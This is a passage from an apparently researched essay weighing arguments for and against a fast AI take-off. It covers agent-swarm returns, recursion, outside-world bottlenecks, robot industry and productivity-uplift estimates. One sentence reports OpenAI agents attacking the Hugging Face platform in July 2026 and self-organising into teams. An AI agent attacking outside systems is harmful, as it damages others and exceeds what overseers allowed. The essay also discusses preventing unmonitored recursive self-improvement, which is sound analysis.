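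Naam expects superhuman AI in fields where a computer can check the answers, and thinks it already exists in games and is arriving in the most formal parts of mathematics. He does not think this skill brings good judgement elsewhere, because today's models still need far more training data than people and struggle to learn from experience. This answers people who treat a solved Millennium problem as a sign of general superintelligence, but it is a weaker answer to Patel, whose argument requires AI to be superhuman only at AI research.

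### Can large groups of agents make up the difference?

Lambert doubts that a company could compensate for its agents' weaknesses for long by running a great many of them. A researcher gains a lot from one coding agent and still more from three or four. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AIs that manage agents to run into the same problem soon. Similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions.

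In October, Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help a company solve many separate problems sooner, but help much less with harder ones. How much they help depends on how steeply returns diminish. The table compares four cases, in which output is proportional to the number of agents raised to different powers.

| Power | Agents needed to double one agent's output | Output of 1,000 agents, compared with one |
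|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 32 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 2 times |

Naam thinks the best evidence on larger groups points to even weaker returns. They may be logarithmic, meaning each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, or each tenfold increase may add less than the last. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment with groups of 4 to 128 agents on one artificial task. Performance peaked at 16 agents and then fell. The peak depends on the task, the model and how the agents communicate, so it could be much higher in real research.

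Some forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume far stronger returns to adding researchers. In one of Forethought's models, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam's objection is weaker against Davidson and Houlden's simulation, because with their median inputs, doubling the number of parallel researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. Part of the simulation's initial jump also comes from copies that think faster, and Naam agrees that speed is useful.

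The difference between 23% and logarithmic returns can still determine whether progress accelerates. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many agents, but the next doubling takes 20% more research. If twice as many agents do 23% more research per month, each doubling takes slightly less time than the last. If doubling the number of agents instead always adds only as much research as one agent produces alone, about 1,000 agents do eleven times the work of one, and 2,000 do twelve times as much. That 9% gain is less than the extra 20% needed, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

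But existing experiments may be a poor guide to future groups, because agents have only recently begun to learn teamwork. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach goals together. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, hundreds of them formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. About 10,000 agents then worked on the Millennium problem that OpenAI solved in September. Naam replies that the size of the group does not show how much the additional agents contributed. A run with 1,000 agents might have succeeded too.

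Large AI teams may also be slowed less by the problems that slow large human teams. New human members need months to learn what the others know, while one copy of a model can pass its knowledge to the rest. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit on useful parallel work as something that better technology can raise. Whether progress explodes then depends partly on how quickly that limit rises. However, Understanding AI warns that groups of agents may be prone to groupthink, in which case thousands of copies could repeat the same mistake.

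Better agents could also matter more than additional ones. Naam's evidence concerns a company adding copies of the same model, but a self-improvement loop would also make each copy smarter. In the AI Futures Project's newer forecasting model, the fastest take-offs usually depend on improvements in research taste, so weak returns from adding copies would not rule them out.

### Weak and strong recursion

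Ball's *Iron Makes Iron*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November, places AI-assisted research in a long history of technologies that helped produce more of themselves. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it. Railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railways. Ball calls this *weak recursion*, in which a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. In *strong recursion*, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened. Like Yudkowsky, he points out that people have not redesigned the human brain.

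Ball sees much weak recursion at AI companies and almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified those tasks, following goals that managers had set. He also points out that companies have enormously increased the compute that runs their AI assistants. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but the compute for running assistants costs money too, so Ball expects the recursion to go only as far as a company's capital allows.

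Ball wrote the post in a personal capacity. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would hurt his employer, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it. He still wants people to keep practical control over AI development, and he supports having outside evaluators inside the largest companies.

Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion helps determine who controls the research, but not how fast it goes. Weak recursion can accelerate too, and Ball thinks it could bring faster progress over the coming year than any so far. Iron is an imperfect comparison because people still did the thinking, as they did with Engelbart's tools. The change from weak to strong recursion could also be gradual, with people setting the goals while AI makes more and more of the decisions that follow from them.

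In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes how far progress might go before AI runs the whole research process. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study. She concludes from the study that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause, but AI does not have to develop a successor alone. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

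### What would count against this view

One of Naam's arguments is already much weaker. According to Noahpinion's summary of his September post, Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. Less than two months later, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The finding doesn't refute his argument about diminishing returns, because a company's pace can double once and then stop rising.

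Lambert has said he would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination. He would then stop seeing AI mainly as a tool that sustains progress while costs rise, and would expect something less predictable. He is unsure whether the companies have already seen such breakthroughs and kept them secret. Experiments in which much larger groups of agents kept solving much harder problems would be evidence against Naam's view. An AI that chose the research goals for its successor and completed the work without people steering it would be evidence against Ball's reading.

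A take-off could begin before any of these things happened, so the pace of improvement is a more direct test. If, at the end of 2027, Anthropic's models are still improving about twice as fast as before, Lambert's account fits well. If the pace has doubled again by then, and faster growth in compute cannot explain it, the losses are not growing fast enough to stop the loop.

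## The case that the outside world sets the pace

The outside world could slow the growth of AI's capabilities or delay only their effects. A fast take-off is a rise in capabilities, so only the first kind of delay could prevent one. It would occur if models could not learn some skills without experience that only the outside world can provide. For example, a model might be unable to predict which drugs will work until laboratories have run more experiments. If the model already designs good drugs but each needs years of clinical trials, the trials delay only AI's effects. With only this second kind of delay, an AI company's research could accelerate for years while hospitals, courts and factories went on working much as before.

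### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did, with people in control of it. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

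The essay separates the *invention* of new methods from *innovation*, which turns them into products, and from the *adoption* and *diffusion* of those products. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, applies the distinction to law. A new version of a language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms start using the tool.

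Each stage has its own speed limit. People need time to learn a new tool, but their progress is fairly predictable. Changing an organisation or a law is harder, because many people have to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, published in their newsletter of the same name, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* cites a finding by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson that general-purpose technologies create broad value only after heavy complementary investment.

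Narayanan and Kapoor do not think recursive self-improvement would remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, a smarter model would not make a court hear a case sooner. They also say that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other constraints hold up the rest. In competitive fields such as law, the gains can cancel out: if AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they extend the argument to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, which they think would still need many further innovations before it raised productivity across industries. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely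 if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

By November 2026 they were taking that possibility more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation, STABL, that will study both self-improvement and the bottlenecks outside AI companies. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with those who treat today's institutions as fixed. Many sceptics, for example, observe that clinical trials take years and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change.

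This makes their forecast less certain. If reforms can shorten clinical trials, the decades that earlier technologies took were partly a matter of choice, and AI's effects could arrive sooner. But slow institutions would also have to adopt those reforms.

### Why some skills are slower to train

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. This is largely because reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score each attempt, and both are easy to produce in code and mathematics. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so an AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose solutions pass the check, and supply them as training data for the next model. Games have the same advantage,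 which is how the program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training.

Legal advice has no automatic check of this kind, so an expert has to judge it. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects teaches models to resist instructions that attackers hide in text. To write realistic attacks, the company needs specialists in breaking AI systems, and the supply of top specialists is limited. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to make such environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

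Other skills have a clear result, but it comes too slowly. A computer that can test a short program in one second can score 86,400 attempts a day, while a business plan that takes a year to succeed or fail yields only one score in that year. A company could try many plans at once, but each would need its own money and customers, and nobody could rerun the year with a single decision changed.

Some knowledge is hard to collect because nobody has written it down. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. He thinks an AI company would need months of recordings at first, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that delays like this would stretch a take-off over several more years.

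The risk of errors can make it harder for AI agents to learn from real work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025, Narayanan argued that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. If a problem arises in one flight booking in 100,000, an agent needs about 100,000 real bookings to encounter it once, and customers may refuse to let an unreliable agent practise with their money. Narayanan thought this helped explain why AI tools for writing research reports were already more useful than shopping agents, since a reader can catch a mistake in a report before acting on it.

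### Ways around the shortage

Cotra replied that practice in one area might carry over to others. She said the companies hope that ten million attempts at video games will let a model learn a lawyer's job from 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. She also doubted that an agent has to become reliable one job at a time. If AI learned to notice its own mistakes and pick up new skills from a few examples, it could become reliable at many jobs at once. Narayanan accepted that this was possible, but expected reliability to improve slowly.

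People already learn efficiently from little experience. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who co-wrote the simulation of a software intelligence explosion, therefore expects automated researchers to find a much better learning algorithm quickly. They could then train it mostly in digital environments and use a little real-world data to check that it works outside them.

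Companies can also pay for more data. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and mentions guesses that they use around 20% of their compute to generate more. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that buying data can close any gap in AI's abilities, because a company can pay enough people to let it record them at work. McIntyre's experience suggests that this wouldn't work yet, because current training methods cannot make good use of such unstructured recordings.

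Simulation has a similar problem, because a simulated office teaches only what its builders know about offices. Today's models do not understand messy workplaces well enough to build good simulations of them. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field, although he also thinks automated researchers could eventually overcome this need. Humans learn from little data, so it is possible, but their example does not show how soon an AI company will find out how to do it, or whether the method will work with today's chips.

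### Does AI research need the outside world?

As Patel argues, AI could master AI research before it is good at other work, such as law or driving. AI companies already have most of the training material for that research and the experts who can judge the results. The data shortage is therefore a weaker objection to a fast take-off in AI research than to the later step of mastering every other profession.

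Reed thinks the shortage also affects AI research. Researchers learn from experience how to choose experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run huge computing clusters, and much of this knowledge has never been recorded. He expects even a very good automated researcher to be worse at inventing new paradigms. In the first tests of open-ended research that Kapoor and colleagues report, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that agents wrote.

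METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks suggests that a lack of outside data is not yet holding back that kind of work. Models are also improving beyond code and mathematics. *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers*, published by MIT FutureTech in April 2026, describes a study of the text-based tasks in American jobs. When the models had the right information, they completed 60% of the tasks without human help and well enough for a manager to call the result minimally sufficient. Only 26% of the results were of superior quality. Performance was rising smoothly across many parts of the economy, so the lack of an automatic check slows improvement in such work but does not stop it.

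In 2025 Cotra asked what Narayanan would think if an AI company's internal records showed AI rapidly gaining the authority of a team leader, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 partly matches Cotra's scenario, but it covers only research and development.

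In a note on Anthropic's chart of this automation, Narayanan denied that an intelligence explosion was close. The chart's highest level of automation was still at zero. He expects that even if AI did every task people can specify, people would keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He cites software engineering as a precedent, where AI now writes nearly all the code in many teams but new versions come out only moderately faster. He also argued that automating tasks does not by itself speed up progress. METR's finding weakens this part of his argument, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks.

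Narayanan would like the human bottleneck to remain because it gives people chances to check what AI is doing. He considers a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. The two camps partly agree here. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, supports preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. A government that enforced such a rule would slow the growth of capabilities directly, whether or not AI still needed outside data.

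### Many users, little change so far

More evidence supports the claim that the outside world slows AI's effects, although some adoption figures seem to contradict it. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of organisations have adopted AI, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor object that such numbers are weak evidence of how much people use AI or what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

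That example also shows how quickly a barrier can fall. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything new. A better product can remove obstacles caused by inconvenience, but it does not make the changes that an organisation such as a hospital would need to make in how it works.

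More recent surveys still find shallow use. In August 2026, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cited a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reported that 37% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey said AI contributed to their operating profits. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable.

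These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy so far, but they are poor evidence against a fast take-off because they could look much the same shortly before one. Cotra fears that companies will use their best AI almost entirely to build better AI, releasing only enough ordinary products to keep investors interested. The outside world would then see little change for a few years, followed by a great deal at once. Narayanan considers this unlikely because he thinks AI must learn much of what it needs from being used by customers. His confidence that the effects will be gradual therefore depends partly on the claim that the outside world slows progress in AI capabilities. If AI can learn enough inside the companies, slow adoption today means people will have less warning of a fast take-off.

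Slow adoption does not protect against some harmful uses of AI, which can come long before the last profession accepts AI and the whole economy has changed. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They propose strengthening society's defences and argue that defenders can use AI too. Competition could also speed up the adoption of AI for lawful uses. Cotra suggested that chief executives might have to leave all their decisions to AI because every rival had done so. Narayanan agreed that companies will depend on AI for more and more of their work, but expected the change to take decades.

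### From better software to new factories

Factories, power plants and spacecraft pose a different problem, because someone has to build them. Cotra has argued that a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably take no more than a year or two to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it does all AI research, but questions the argument's assumption that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back such technologies.

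Epoch AI complains that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions are. It proposes choosing one technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers with a certain speed and certain physical tools, and estimating how long they would need. The only public example it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

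Such calculations are better for showing what is possible than for predicting when it will happen. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but no rocket reached space for another 41 years. AI workers might have made that wait much shorter. Epoch AI asks how much shorter, which depends on how many of those years went into thinking and how many into building and testing.

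In an estimate for industry as a whole, researchers at Forethought describe an *industrial explosion*, in which robots build more robots and factories. They expect it to follow the intelligence explosion at a slower pace. Robots improve more slowly than AI software, and building one takes longer than copying a program.

At first, AI would direct human workers. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, through better instructions, better management and more people moving into manual work. This gain would happen only once, and further growth would depend on robots that can do every physical job, including making more robots.

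Forethought estimates how fast such robots could multiply by starting from American manufacturing, which produces about one dollar of value a year for every two dollars of buildings and equipment. If all of that output became new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. A separate calculation of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction also gives about a year.

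The doublings could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which Forethought takes as evidence that even complex machines could eventually multiply very quickly.

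The one-year estimate is less reliable than the agreement between the two calculations suggests. Both are based on prices, but a factory that could repay its cost in a year may still take several years to plan, license and build. Both also assume robots that AI can control as skilfully as people control their own bodies, and do not estimate how long those will take to develop. Forethought acknowledges that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace, and that societies might choose not to expand this fast.

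Even on Forethought's figures, industry would lag far behind software. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software's first doubling takes about 11 days. A software take-off lasting less than a year could end before the number of robots had doubled once.

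## From a researcher's saved time to a better model

An eleven-day doubling of software is possible only if AI does all of the research. At present AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others, and Amdahl's law puts a number on how much the slow parts hold back the whole. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

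1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on coding, 40 on waiting for experiments, and 20 on judgement (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes four hours and the whole cycle takes 64, so research moves 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the cycle would still take 60 hours, and research would move 1.67 times as fast. Making coding instant would therefore save only four more hours, while halving the wait for experiments would save 20.

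Research is also only one source of progress. If research and growing compute each supply half, making research 1.56 times as fast makes progress 0.5 × 1.56 + 0.5 = 1.28 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through research alone would require research to go three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. The cycle would then have to take about 33 hours. With coding already down to four hours, experiments and judgement would have to fit into the other 29, so they would also have to go about twice as fast.

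The shares in this example are invented, but AI's help is this uneven in practice. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Judgement has improved less. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

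### More code than people can check

Faster coding can also slow other steps, because somebody has to check the code. METR's *Notes* summarise a test from March 2026 in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. A reviewer does not know in advance which half to reject. If checking AI-written code added ten hours to the cycle above, the overall speed-up from coding ten times faster would fall from 1.56 to 1.35.

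At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, Claude now reads proposed changes before they go into the codebase. The company estimated that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Claude's reviews relieve the human reviewers but cannot yet replace them.

Coordination takes time as well. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. One employee regretted that people now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of each other. Claude is faster, but colleagues may learn less about each other's work. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect.

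### METR's trials

Amdahl's law takes the gain on each task as given, but that gain is hard to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the most careful early attempt, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The trial covered sixteen experienced developers and 246 real tasks in large software projects, which the developers had known for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

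The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed the cut had been 20%. Experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take a long time, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also produced 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, so anyone measuring output by lines of code would have concluded that AI was helping.

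This slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against generalising from it, because the developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were large and had strict standards. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect and the measured effect is more relevant today, since many newer figures come from asking people how much AI helps them.

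METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so both results are compatible with no effect.

A worse problem was that the trial missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Developers who ran several agents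 at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

### Speed and value

METR then tried a method that let people keep using AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. By this estimate, the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

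METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help and spend part of the day on other work. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the old speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, so the researcher seems to be 2.5 times as productive.

But suppose this researcher used to split an eight-hour day equally between coding and meetings, and needs no more code than before. The coding now takes one hour and the meetings still take four, so the old day's work takes five hours and the gain is only 1.6. The 2.5 figure is higher because it counts the extra code as worth all the hours it would have taken to write by hand.

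Often it is worth less. METR uses the name *Cadillac tasks* for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. In a survey by Anthropic, 27% of the work that staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. METR checked eight code changes by one of its employees and found that such work made up about half the time all eight would have taken without AI.

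People report smaller gains from AI when asked about value than when asked about speed. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for the three questions on value were only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could check the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gain.

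### Fourfold and twelvefold gains at Anthropic

In Anthropic's own surveys, staff have reported larger productivity gains with each generation of models. Their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models made the company's work as a whole perhaps 15% to 20% faster.

The early surveys were poor. METR reviewed the one Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report and criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk.

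The March poll, which had a median of four, was better in some ways. It had 130 respondents, and the question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still discounts the answers because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It also cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

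By October the figure had tripled. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) instead gives 12 as the upper end of the answers. It adds that METR, which saw the polls during its investigation, considered them very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

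### What eight times the code implies

Kwa's estimate starts from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person, and does not depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. Anthropic considers the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

An eightfold increase in code is hard to reconcile with the strictest form of Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, they could only do twice as much research, so they would need at most twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much, either they have found ways to do research with more code and less of everything else, or much of the new code is not worth having.

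Kwa mostly believes the first explanation. He uses a standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which extra code always helps but each additional line helps less:

uplift = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, every doubling of code makes a researcher about 41% more productive. Eight times the code is three doublings, which makes a researcher 2.83 times as productive.

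This formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa also varies how easily code can replace other work, and the answer hardly changes.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed to produce eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor replacement) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the basic formula) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
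| 2 (code is a good replacement) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding almost cancel out when code has increased about eightfold, so the overall productivity gain is similar in both cases. This is partly a coincidence, because they cancel exactly when code has increased by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

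The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The same formula gives an uplift of 2.3 if the share is 40%, as in the 100-hour cycle, and exactly 2 if it is a third.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Among ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, tasks with AI produced about 1.8 times as many lines, though with so few people the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for both problems lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers might also write useless code because working with AI is fun.

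Nate Rush, who helped run that trial, thinks these problems are serious enough to invalidate the argument. He suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code as before. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Kwa's best reply is that longer code cannot explain most of the increase after the end of 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then and newer models do not seem much wordier. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The reply is weaker against the objection that people could produce more low-value code as coding got easier. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate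 would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His final guess is about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, earlier guessed that even when AI writes 90% of a company's code, the company's engineers are probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to write. A reader objected that developers at a good company are responsible for what they merge, so Redwood's guess could only be right if the quality of merged code had fallen a great deal. Anthropic's staff do not report such a fall. Many of them thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the middle of 2026. But even well-written code has little value if nobody much needed what it does.

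### From uplift to the pace of progress

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* supposes that the March poll is right and works out what would follow. It counts a gain as fourfold only if Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. This is a much bigger gain than doing last week's tasks four times as fast, because those tasks include work that nobody would have chosen without AI. It is also worth more than having four times as many employees.

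Redwood Research converts uplift into research speed by raising it to the power 0.55, because faster researchers still share the same compute for experiments. A true fourfold gain would make research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from training with more compute, so the pace of progress would rise about 1.75 times. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates.

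| Uplift | Research speed-up | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's own guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's basic estimate) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (staff poll, March) | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 12 (staff polls, October) | 3.9 | 2.9 |

By this estimate, writing eight times as much code makes progress about one and a half times as fast. The exponent is a guess, though, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

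Anthropic's view of this conversion is much less alarming. It said that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40-fold if that uplift was fourfold. Redwood Research estimates that doubling would take about 5.3-fold uplift, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold. Redwood suspects that Anthropic either uses a very different model, which Redwood thinks it should publish, or does not believe that its poll measures real uplift.

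Redwood Research did not believe the claim of a fourfold gain, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would estimate something closer to 1.5 times. If it had believed the claim, it would have moved its median date for full coding automation from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Most of that change would have come from learning that AI was already more capable than it had thought.

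The scepticism about the polls seems to have held up better than the guess of 1.55. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 1.7 times. Under Redwood's formula, that requires an uplift of about 3.7, far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October but more than twice Redwood's guess of 1.55 for the spring.

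### A bet against Amdahl's law

These estimates are all far below the multipliers in AI 2027, where research goes five times as fast once AI can do all the coding. In the 100-hour cycle, even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast, because 60 hours of experiments and judgement would remain. A fivefold speedup would require a 20-hour cycle, so the experiments and judgement would also have to go three times as fast.

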